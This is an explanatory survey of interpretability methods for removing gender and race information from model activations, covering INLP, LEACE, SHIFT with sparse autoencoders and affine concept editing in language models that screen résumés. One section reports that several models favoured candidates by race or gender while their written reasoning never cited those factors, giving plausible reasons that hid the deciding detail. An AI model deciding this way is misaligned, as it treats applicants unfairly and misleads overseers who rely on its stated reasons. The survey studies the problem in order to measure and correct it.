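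Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But smaller models trained without a remainder performed enough worse that the team decided to keep it. Neither test removed the unnamed concepts, which could represent gender or any other consideration that nobody listed.

Barbiero and colleagues left the unnamed concepts out of the calculation and measured how far the model's final activations depended on anything other than the most active named concepts. On a scale from 0 (no other dependence) to 1, the result fell below 0.1 with about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the list. This doesn't show how much the complete model relies on named concepts, since it excludes the unnamed ones. When the researchers kept only 16 concepts active, the output depended on exactly those 16, but the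 model's predictions got worse.

Deleting a named concept from Steerling-8B may also leave a copy of it among the unnamed concepts. Training penalises overlap between the two groups, but measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the team trained the model to follow instructions.

Strengthening a concept was difficult at first. After the main training, Madsen and colleagues added the directions for 72 concepts to the model's activations and had another language model rate the resulting text. The text scored 1.07 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt instead produced text that expressed it almost as strongly (0.91) and was much better written (1.59). Some less common concepts did not become active at any strength. The team then trained the model to respond to these edits, which raised the score for expressing the concept to 1.25 and the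 score for quality to 1.06.

The loss of general ability from adding concepts is hard to isolate. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but their developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without concepts on the same data, and concluded that this loss did not grow with scale.

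### Reducing the list

A person can review 40 concepts but not 33,732. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to build a short list for a particular task. The method starts with an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A small concept model is then trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs, beginning with one feature and adding another in each round.

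To choose the next feature, the method finds examples where the two models disagree most, and looks for features in the parts of the input that only the teacher uses. It then gives each candidate a score:

score = |c · R| / |c|

Here c lists how active the feature is on each example, R lists what the small model has failed to reproduce, and |c| is the length of the list c. Suppose R is (3, 0, 4) for three news articles. A feature with activations (1, 0, 1) scores 7/√2, or 4.9, and one with activations (0, 1, 1) scores 4/√2, or 2.8. The method adds the first. (When there are several classes, R has a column for each, and the score combines them.)

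After the selection, the method trains the small model to work with any number of features from the start of the list. The model can then classify an easy article with the first few features and use more for a difficult one. Across six image datasets and two text datasets, the small models stayed close to the teacher's accuracy while using about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods that need no concept labels. The text tasks were sorting text into categories, which needs far fewer concepts than writing text.

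People or language models name the features only after the method has chosen them, so the list initially describes what the teacher uses. If the teacher had learned from biased admissions scores, the method would probably select features related to gender, because they help reproduce the teacher's decisions. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person review the final list, which is practical with a few dozen concepts. The reviewer could then delete the gender features, but proxies among the remaining features could still carry part of the bias.

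## A classifier that guesses professions from gender

A person can review a few dozen named concepts, but many classifiers have no such list. They take a whole document as input, and their activations encode gender along with other information from the text. Researchers have tried two ways to stop such a classifier from using gender. The first uses records of people's gender to find the directions in the activations that encode it, then erases those directions. The second splits the activations into features, and a person chooses which ones the classifier should ignore.

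Both approaches have been tested on the same data. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies by searching for lines that start with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse". The profession in that line, one of 28, is the label, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest of the biography. The dataset records each person as male or female based on the pronouns in the biography.

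The simplest classifier in the study uses only which words appear. It recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would get a group with an even higher share of men than the profession. When the researchers deleted first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", 5.5% of its predictions changed. Of the female rappers it recognised only after the swap, it had previously labelled 14.7% as models.

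Deleting names, pronouns and titles from all the biographies reduced the gaps between men and women with little effect on accuracy, but large gaps remained in some professions. In data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, new classifiers could still predict gender correctly from the remaining text 65.5 to 68.2% of the time. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" served as proxies for gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it unfeasible to delete every word that correlates with gender because there are so many.

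### Erasing gender one direction at a time

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) edits the activations instead. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender and then ablates the direction that classifier uses. The gender classifier then gives everyone the same score, but a new one trained on the edited activations may still predict gender from another direction. INLP ablates that direction too, and repeats the process until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing.

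The researchers applied INLP to the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, and retrained the layer that predicts professions. They measured bias by comparing how often the classifier recognises women and men in each profession:

gap = √(average over professions of (women's rate − men's rate)²)

If the differences in two professions are 0.3 and −0.1, the gap is √((0.09 + 0.01)/2), or 0.22. INLP reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The procedure trained 300 gender classifiers and removed a direction for each, which might also have removed useful information. When the input was word counts instead of BERT's activations, accuracy rose slightly, from 78.2% to 80.1%.

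Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. In a separate test on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, the researchers removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "he" and "she". A linear classifier could still identify a word's gender association 80.7% of the time. After ten rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 54.4%.

### When no linear predictor can find gender

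This kind of erasure is complete when no linear predictor of gender can beat a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that this happens if and only if the average activations of men and women are the same. A linear predictor multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It beats a constant guess if its average loss is lower under some convex loss function, such as the usual training losses.

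One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, replacing several predictions by their average never increases the average loss. Suppose we replace every woman's prediction by the women's average, and every man's by the men's average. For a linear predictor, a group's average prediction equals the prediction for the group's average activations. If the two groups have the same average activations, everyone now has the same prediction, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

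For the other half, suppose the averages differ. Adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant guess lowers the usual classification loss, so the constant guess was not the best linear predictor.

The theorem suggests a direct edit, which the paper calls least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). The general formula covers any number of groups. With two, it becomes

edited x = x − s(x) d

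s(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

- x is one person's list of activations, and μ is the average over everyone.
- d is the men's average minus the women's average.
- Σ is a table of how much the activations vary, separately and together.
- s(x) is a linear score for gender, scaled so that the average scores of men and women differ by exactly 1.

Because the average scores differ by 1, subtracting s(x)d closes the gap between the averages. Among all edits that multiply activations by fixed numbers and add constants, LEACE closes this gap with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

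In the toy layer from the hiring example, the average activations are (5, 2) for men and (3, 2) for women, so d is (2, 0). Suppose the second activation represents career length, and the first mixes career length with gender. The formula gives each of the two men a score of 0.5 and each of the two women a score of −0.5.

| Person | Original activations | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
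| Man, short career | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | (3, 1) |
| Man, long career | (6, 3) | (4.5, 4.5) | (5, 3) |
| Woman, short career | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) |
| Woman, long career | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (5, 3) |

After LEACE, men and women with careers of the same length have identical activations, and both activations still reflect career length. INLP does worse here because it also erases career length. The first activation minus the second is 3 for men and 1 for women, so the first gender classifier relies on the direction (1, −1). Ablating it leaves averages of (3.5, 3.5) for men and (2.5, 2.5) for women. These still differ, so a second round removes the direction (1, 1), leaving everyone at (0, 0).

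A third option is to set the first activation to its average of 4 for everyone. This also makes the averages equal, but the average squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues tested a single projection of this kind on word vectors. It blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the relations between other words less.

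On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened again to 0.158.

The choice of method also affects what else an edit disturbs. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, erasing it with LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while an older method that ignores correlations between activations raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model does use parts of speech, but a researcher with only the older method would have overestimated how much.

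### What other predictors can still read

Giving men and women the same average activations doesn't remove all information about gender. Suppose an activation is always 0 for men, and is −1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. But a nonlinear rule that uses the activation's absolute value identifies everyone's gender correctly.

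*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much gender information can remain after a weaker edit. It examined two sets of "debiased" word vectors, whose developers had tried to remove the difference between "he" and "she" from words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most associated with men in the original vectors and the 500 most associated with women. A program that groups similar items without using labels could still separate the male-associated words from the female-associated ones, with 92.5% accuracy in one debiased set and 85.6% in the other.

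A nonlinear classifier, trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others, identified the original gender association of 88.9% of the test words after one edit and 96.5% after the other. The edits had moved "nurse" away from explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring model could learn to penalise one of these words and extend the penalty to the rest.

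Those edits targeted one direction and did not make the group averages equal, so the result doesn't show how well LEACE would have done. In a closer test by Ravfogel and colleagues, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another type of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure to recover gender is weak evidence that the information is gone.

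In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) therefore trained a neural network to predict gender and used its gradients to decide how to change each list of activations. This method blocks more kinds of predictor, but not necessarily all of them. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

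How much this matters depends on the layers after the edit. If the only one left is a linear layer that predicts the profession, it can't reconstruct gender by a nonlinear rule. An edit in the middle of a network offers less protection because the later layers are nonlinear. LEACE guarantees equal averages only for the data used to fit it, so they may differ for new people.

### When gender and profession overlap

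Another reason the gap returned after refitting is that LEACE equalises the averages of all men and all women, whereas the gap compares men and women within the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that if gender and profession are associated, no edit can equalise both the overall averages and the averages within each profession while keeping a linear signal for the profession.

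The proof is short. Suppose there are only nurses and professors, and men and women in the same profession have the same average activations: N for nurses and P for professors. If a share p of women and a share q of men are nurses, then

women's average − men's average = (p − q)(N − P)

The overall averages are equal only if the right-hand side is zero. If p and q differ, this requires N = P, and by the theorem above no linear predictor can then tell the professions apart.

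Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of women but only 20% of men are nurses. One activation is 1 for nurses and 0 for professors, and another records gender. LEACE sets the second to the same value for everyone, and changes the first as follows:

| Person | Profession activation before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female professor | 0 | −0.3 |
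| Male professor | 0 | 0.3 |

Men and women now both average 0.5. But within each profession, men score 0.6 higher than women, so anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from the score. The female nurses and male professors, who make up most of the data, are now 0.4 apart instead of 1. In real data, where values vary from person to person, a classifier would confuse some of these nurses and professors with each other.

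He and colleagues found both effects in real images. They tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image models. In all four, the attribute erased by LEACE could still be detected among photographs that shared the other attribute. They also studied chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the erased attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure had looked successful across all patients because predicting the tube from the erased activations worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

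Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis but leaves in whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. It recovered most of the accuracy LEACE had lost, and left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in INLP, training each gender classifier on people from a single profession.

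Erasing an attribute lowers accuracy more when the attribute is more strongly correlated with the label. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted whether tweets were happy or sad while removing information about whether the writer used African American English. INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% when half of the happy tweets came from such writers, and from 84% to 67% when 80% did.

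In the extreme case, where every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, the average representation for women is also the average for nurses. Making the averages for men and women equal therefore makes the averages for the two professions equal as well. No erasure method can separate gender from profession in such data using labels alone.

### Asking a person which features are relevant

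Marks and colleagues built this worst case from the biographies. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model with 70 million parameters, using only male professors and female nurses. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier got 61.9% of the professions right, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

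Their method for repairing it, sparse human-interpretable feature trimming (SHIFT), has four steps.

1. Attribution scores identify the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training biographies. Here there were 67.
2. A person inspects each feature, looking at the text that activates it most strongly and the words whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote words associated with women.
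3. The engineer sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. As an optional last step, the engineer retrains the classifier on the same biographies with the features still switched off.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Answers that match gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
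| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the balanced data, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time. The figures imply that the edit modestly reduced accuracy on the groups in the training data, male professors and female nurses, from about 99% to 92.5%, and that retraining brought it back up to 95%. Accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose from about 25% to 84.5% after the edit, then to 91% after retraining.

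SHIFT didn't need labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, because a person supplied the information that the training data lacked. A person who sees that a feature responds to "she" knows that the feature isn't evidence of being a nurse. The examples used to interpret the features came from ordinary unlabelled text, and SHIFT used the balanced biographies only for testing. For comparison, the researchers used the balanced gender labels to choose 55 features automatically. This gave the same overall accuracy as the human choice but lower accuracy for the worst group.

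The same procedure failed with neurons, the model's individual units. The researchers could recognise a meaning in almost none of them, so they couldn't decide which to remove and abandoned the attempt. Even when they used the balanced labels to select 55 neurons, accuracy on the worst group was only 41.5%. Neurons often mix unrelated concepts, so removing one probably removes useful information along with gender information, while other neurons still carry gender information.

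### Gender that the features miss

SHIFT can remove only what the SAE's features represent. It leaves the error term, the part of the activations that the features fail to reproduce, unedited. Suppose gender adds 4 points to the score for "nurse", 3 through recognisable features and 1 through the error term. Ablating those features leaves 1 point. Retraining could increase that remaining effect, because gender still predicts every label in the training data.

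Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested the effect of missing features by keeping only the first 4,096 of an SAE's 32,768 features. With this smaller set, the worst group's accuracy after SHIFT was only 48.6%, and the classifier's answers still matched gender 68.2% of the time. Retraining raised the worst group's accuracy to 57.1% but did not reduce how often the answers matched gender.

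They also developed specialised SAEs, which learn more of the features that are rare in general text but common in one subject. Starting from five biographies, they retrieved similar passages from the language model's training data and trained the SAEs further on those. The specialised version of the small dictionary brought accuracy on the worst group to 78.8%. With the full dictionary, specialisation raised that accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining the classifier, and from 89.0% to 89.5% with retraining.

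The jump from 76.0% may overstate the benefit of changing the SAE. Muhamed and colleagues used balanced gender labels to choose which features to remove, and tuned the number removed on held-out biographies. The 76.0% for ordinary SAEs is the same figure Marks and colleagues got when they chose features by human judgement. If it came from that experiment, the two results differ in how the features were chosen as well as in the SAE.

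*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) addresses the same limit by combining several SAEs. In one version, each new SAE learns to represent the error the earlier ones left. The combined SAEs reconstructed activations better than a single SAE with as many features, and were also better at removing unwanted correlations from classifiers. A larger set of features still leaves some error and gives a person more to review.

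### Automating the judge

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model read the passages that most activated each feature and the words the feature promoted, then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to gender and to profession.

The researchers compared its ratings with their own on a measure called Cohen's kappa:

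kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so it is 0.6 if two raters agree on 80% of features and would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is moderate agreement. The language model tended to miss real connections, so an automated edit could remove a feature relevant to the profession.

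Karvonen and colleagues wanted a test of SAEs more than a better classifier. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

score = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

For the original experiment without retraining, this would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The method also worked on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, and on a second dataset of product reviews. Marks and colleagues needed SAEs at many places in the model, but a single SAE was often enough with newer designs.

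The same paper proposes testing for off-target effects by training a separate classifier for each of several classes, ablating the features most relevant to one class, and comparing the damage to that classifier with the damage to the others. If ablating the features for "nurse" lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by 3, the edit is fairly well targeted. If all the classifiers lose 20 points, the features are not specific to nurses.

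### Larger models and simpler alternatives

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, compared SHIFT with a faster method, CircuitLasso, on Pythia-70M and two larger Gemma models. CircuitLasso fits a linear classifier directly to the SAE features at one layer by minimising

prediction loss + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero. A person then reviews the features with the largest remaining weights and removes those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to find the features, and SHIFT took 908. These times exclude the human review, which could easily take longer than the computation. Reviewers checked 59 features for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT.

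| Method | Gemma-2-2B, profession accuracy | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession accuracy | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso and retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
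| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Linear probe on a few SAE features | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Ablation alone produced most of the improvement in Pythia-70M, but it was much less effective in the Gemma models without retraining. This was probably because removing the features shifted the scores so that the classifier chose one profession too often. Remaining reliance on gender is a less likely cause, since the edited Gemma-2-2B classifier's answers matched gender only 51.6% of the time. Retraining can correct such a shift, and retraining on male professors and female nurses did not make the classifier rely on gender again.

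The last three rows show that SHIFT stands out less on Gemma-2-9B than it did on Pythia-70M. Concept bottleneck probing gives a classifier only the similarity between the model's activations and a list of concepts, which plays much the same role as the permitted criteria in the admissions experiment. Its worst-group accuracy on Pythia-70M was 67.7%, below SHIFT's 76.0%. On Gemma-2-9B it did slightly better than SHIFT with retraining, and a probe restricted to a few SAE features did nearly as well. Larger models may represent professions clearly enough for several methods to find them.

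These results answer the question about size better than the question about the task. Nurses and professors do different work and use different vocabulary, so a person can usually tell whether a feature concerns the job. Physicians and surgeons would be harder to separate. The original dataset has 28 professions, and a feature that is irrelevant to one may matter to another. The word "women" may reveal a nurse's gender or refer to a specialty in women's health. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, men and women in the same profession may have different specialties, so removing everything associated with gender could also remove facts about their work.

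The biography tests also don't show whether an edit works on another kind of text, such as a job application, because the training and test biographies came from the same collection. Researchers have since applied affine edits, the family that includes LEACE, to race and gender in language models that screen applicants. Ablating a feature can also increase other biases, but the SHIFT experiments measured only profession and gender, so they would not have detected this.

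## Race and gender in language models that screen job applicants

A company that screens applicants with a general language model puts details of the job and a résumé into a prompt and asks whether to interview the candidate. This setup usually lacks the small final layer that researchers can retrain after editing a classifier that sorts biographies. The easiest safeguard is to add an instruction not to discriminate.

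In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions and then tried editing the model's activations instead. They gave the model 111 real résumés from the information technology sector, each with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and measured the effect of race or gender by the gap in interview rates between the versions.

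The researchers wrote or borrowed four anti-bias instructions. The shortest states that discrimination is illegal. Another forbids discrimination against or in favour of disadvantaged groups. A third tells the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the longest sets out principles of fair hiring.

### Instructions that fail when the prompt becomes realistic

The instructions seemed to work in a simple prompt. Averaged over all four instructions, the racial gap was under 2 percentage points in each of four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap rose to 10.3 points in Gemma-3 12B and 11.6 points in Mistral Small 24B. Even under the instruction that forbids favouring disadvantaged groups, Gemma-3 12B recommended interviews for 70.7% of the Black versions and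 60.8% of the White versions.

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same details. Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer narrowed the gaps. Karvonen and Marks describe them as no longer measurable, although their figures for GPT-4o still average 3.8 points. The gaps grew again when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Under one of the instructions, GPT-4o then recommended 34.7% of the women and 21.6% of the men.

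The substantial gaps all favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's careers page mentions people "from all backgrounds", so the researchers deleted the passages about diversity to check whether they caused the gaps. The gaps stayed about the same size. They also appeared with a description of Palantir, a data analysis company, and a job in Texas.

Arcuschin and colleagues later found effects in the same direction when they ran their automated search on the same collection of résumés. Female names or pronouns raised interview rates in five of seven models, and so did names associated with Black Americans. The effects were smaller, about 3 to 5 points, which fits the earlier result because these models always reasoned before answering. This replication covers the gaps but not the edit that Karvonen and Marks used to remove them, and that edit seems to have no independent replication on this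 task.

### Reasons that leave out race and gender

An employer may not be able to catch discrimination by reading a model's stated reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three commercial models for words related to race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it, using only settings with a statistically significant race or gender gap. They found no case with either method in which a model gave race or gender as part of its justification.

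They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its longer, trained reasoning switched on, and its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the name and pronouns flipped the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never cited those details as a factor.

One of these résumés belonged to an electrical engineer with about 20 years of experience, mostly in military and government work. The model gave the candidate an interview when the name was Tamika Williams and rejected the same candidate when the name was Todd Baker. Both times, it noted that the experience was outside the private sector and that the résumé could look more polished. It judged that Williams's skills would transfer, but treated the two concerns as decisive for Baker. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a reviewer who read only one would have no reason to suspect that the name mattered.

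Other models mention demographics more often. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 brought up one consideration related to race in 6% of its answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5%. But a mention also doesn't reliably show that a model used the consideration, because Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

### Moving each activation to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing to reduce the influence of race and gender. Other researchers had developed this method to study why models refuse requests. It finds a direction in the model's activations for each attribute and moves the representation of every candidate to the same point along that direction. The method has four steps, which Karvonen and Marks carried out separately at each layer.

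The first step is to average the model's activations over every token in texts about people in each of the two groups, such as White and Black. This gives two lists of average activations, r₊ and r₋. The texts were short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which a language model wrote for an earlier study.

The second step subtracts one average from the other and divides each entry by σ, the standard deviation of that activation:

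d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. Without the scaling, a few activations with very large values could dominate the direction even if they carried little information about race. Dividing d by its length gives u, a direction of length 1.

The third step finds the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

The last step applies while the model reads an application. For each list of activations v, the edit measures the position along u and shifts it to the midpoint:

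edited v = v − (v·u − b) u

With race and gender together, the edit subtracts one such correction for each. It does this at every layer and for every token.

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (65, 45) for White names and (35, 25) for Black names, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. The difference is (30, 20). Dividing each component by its standard deviation gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector u is (0.6, 0.8). The groups' positions along u are 0.6 × 65 + 0.8 × 45 = 75 and 0.6 × 35 + 0.8 × 25 = 41, and the midpoint is 58.

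A new résumé has activations (50, 60). Its position is 0.6 × 50 + 0.8 × 60 = 78, which is 20 above the midpoint. The edit subtracts 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (12, 16), leaving (38, 44). The new position is 0.6 × 38 + 0.8 × 44 = 58, which is the midpoint.

The edit leaves some information about race in the activations. In the example, the groups' averages become (54.8, 31.4) and (45.2, 38.6). Both are at 58 along u, but they still differ because the scaling tilted u away from the line between the two averages. A linear classifier could therefore still tell the groups apart, which LEACE would have prevented. The race and gender corrections can also interfere slightly with each other. If the dot product of the two directions is 0.1, a gender correction of 10 moves the position for race 1 point off its midpoint. Karvonen and Marks wanted to change decisions, and said they were not trying to remove every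 trace of race and gender from the model.

### Why zero was the wrong target for Gemma-3

The researchers first tried the simpler edit of setting the position along each direction to zero. In early trials, this worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

The toy layer suggests why. Setting the new résumé's position to zero subtracts 78 × (0.6, 0.8) = (46.8, 62.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), far from the values in the tens that later layers normally receive. Most of the 78 is the same for applicants of every race, and moving the position to the midpoint keeps this shared part.

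Gemma-3 has unusually large activations, so zeroing a direction may remove much more from it than from other models. Karvonen and Marks offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it directly. They also found that the scaling in the second step helped preserve Gemma-3's general abilities.

### What the edit changed

The table shows the results with Meta's details, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive gap means that the model favoured Black or female candidates. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, to check for damage to the model's general abilities.

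| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

Most of the remaining gaps were under 1 point, and average gaps stayed below 2.5 points in all settings tested. When the prompt combined details of General Motors with the top-10% rule, the edit cut average racial gaps of up to 5.7 points to less than 1.

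These averages make the edit look more precise than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Mistral favoured White candidates by 3.2 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 points under another. Gemma-3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points under one instruction. Each interview rate comes from a little over 200 decisions, so a gap of 5.4 points amounts to 12 decisions and could be partly due to chance. An employer will normally use one instruction, so the result for that instruction matters more than the average.

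The edit also changed how many people got interviews. In the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, overall interview rates moved by at most 1.8 points. They moved much more in the realistic ones:

| Model and candidates | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, White | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B, Black | 45.5% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B, White | 48.3% | 66.9% |
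| Gemma-3 12B, Black | 58.6% | 67.1% |

Mistral's gap closed almost entirely because the model recommended fewer Black candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, the recommendation rates for both groups rose above the favoured group's original rate. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but correcting bias doesn't easily explain why both groups gained. The increase looks more like an off-target effect that made the model less selective. With the top-10% rule and General Motors, the edited Gemma-3 12B recommended about 74% of candidates, up from 59%. An employer could compensate by requiring a stronger preference for "yes" over "no", but would then have to measure the gaps again.

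### From names in artificial texts to colleges on real résumés

The edit worked on long, real résumés even though the directions came from short artificial texts. In a harder test, the researchers removed names and pronouns from the résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. They paired Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, where most students are not Black. The colleges in each pair are in the same city and have broadly similar academic standing.

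Mentioning Howard or Morehouse raised interview rates by an average of 7.6 points in both Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small. After the edit, the gaps were 2.1 and 1.0 points in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the college may also indicate prestige or region. But the edit used a direction learned from race and removed most of the effect, which is good evidence that the models treated the college as a proxy for race. A comparison with random directions would have made the evidence stronger, but the researchers don't report one.

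An earlier study makes this transfer surprising. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models read short, invented profiles of applicants for university admission or a job, each with a few qualifications and a name that suggested one of four racial groups. For each profile, the researchers recorded 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection under each group's names, then multiplied the standard deviation of the four numbers by 100. The bias score is the average of these results over all profiles. A profile gets 50 if it is accepted with two groups' names and rejected with the other two, and 0 if all four decisions are the same.

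Instructions against discrimination failed in these models even with simple prompts. The simplest instruction raised Gemma's bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Others made Gemma reject every applicant, which gives a bias score of zero but makes the model useless to an employer.

To find where the models represented race, Nguyen and Tan looked for a set of directions that could stand in for the name. They took the activations for one applicant, replaced the part along these directions with the part from a second applicant, and checked whether the decision changed as it would if the first applicant had the second one's name:

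edited activations = part of applicant 1 outside the directions + part of applicant 2 along them

Training adjusted the directions until the two kinds of change agreed as often as possible. The best set for Gemma had 500 dimensions out of 2,048, and agreement on new cases reached 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring. To reduce bias, the researchers gave every applicant the same average values along those directions. Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring, reductions of 58% and 38%. Setting the values to zero reduced bias further in admissions but made Gemma reject every applicant in hiring, much as zeroing disabled Gemma-3. In LLaMA, averaging reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

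Averaging activations along the race directions learned from admissions also worked in hiring, where it reduced the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. But when the same admissions profile was written as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8. Replacing all the activations at that layer with their average lowered it to 5.1, so the race directions contributed little.

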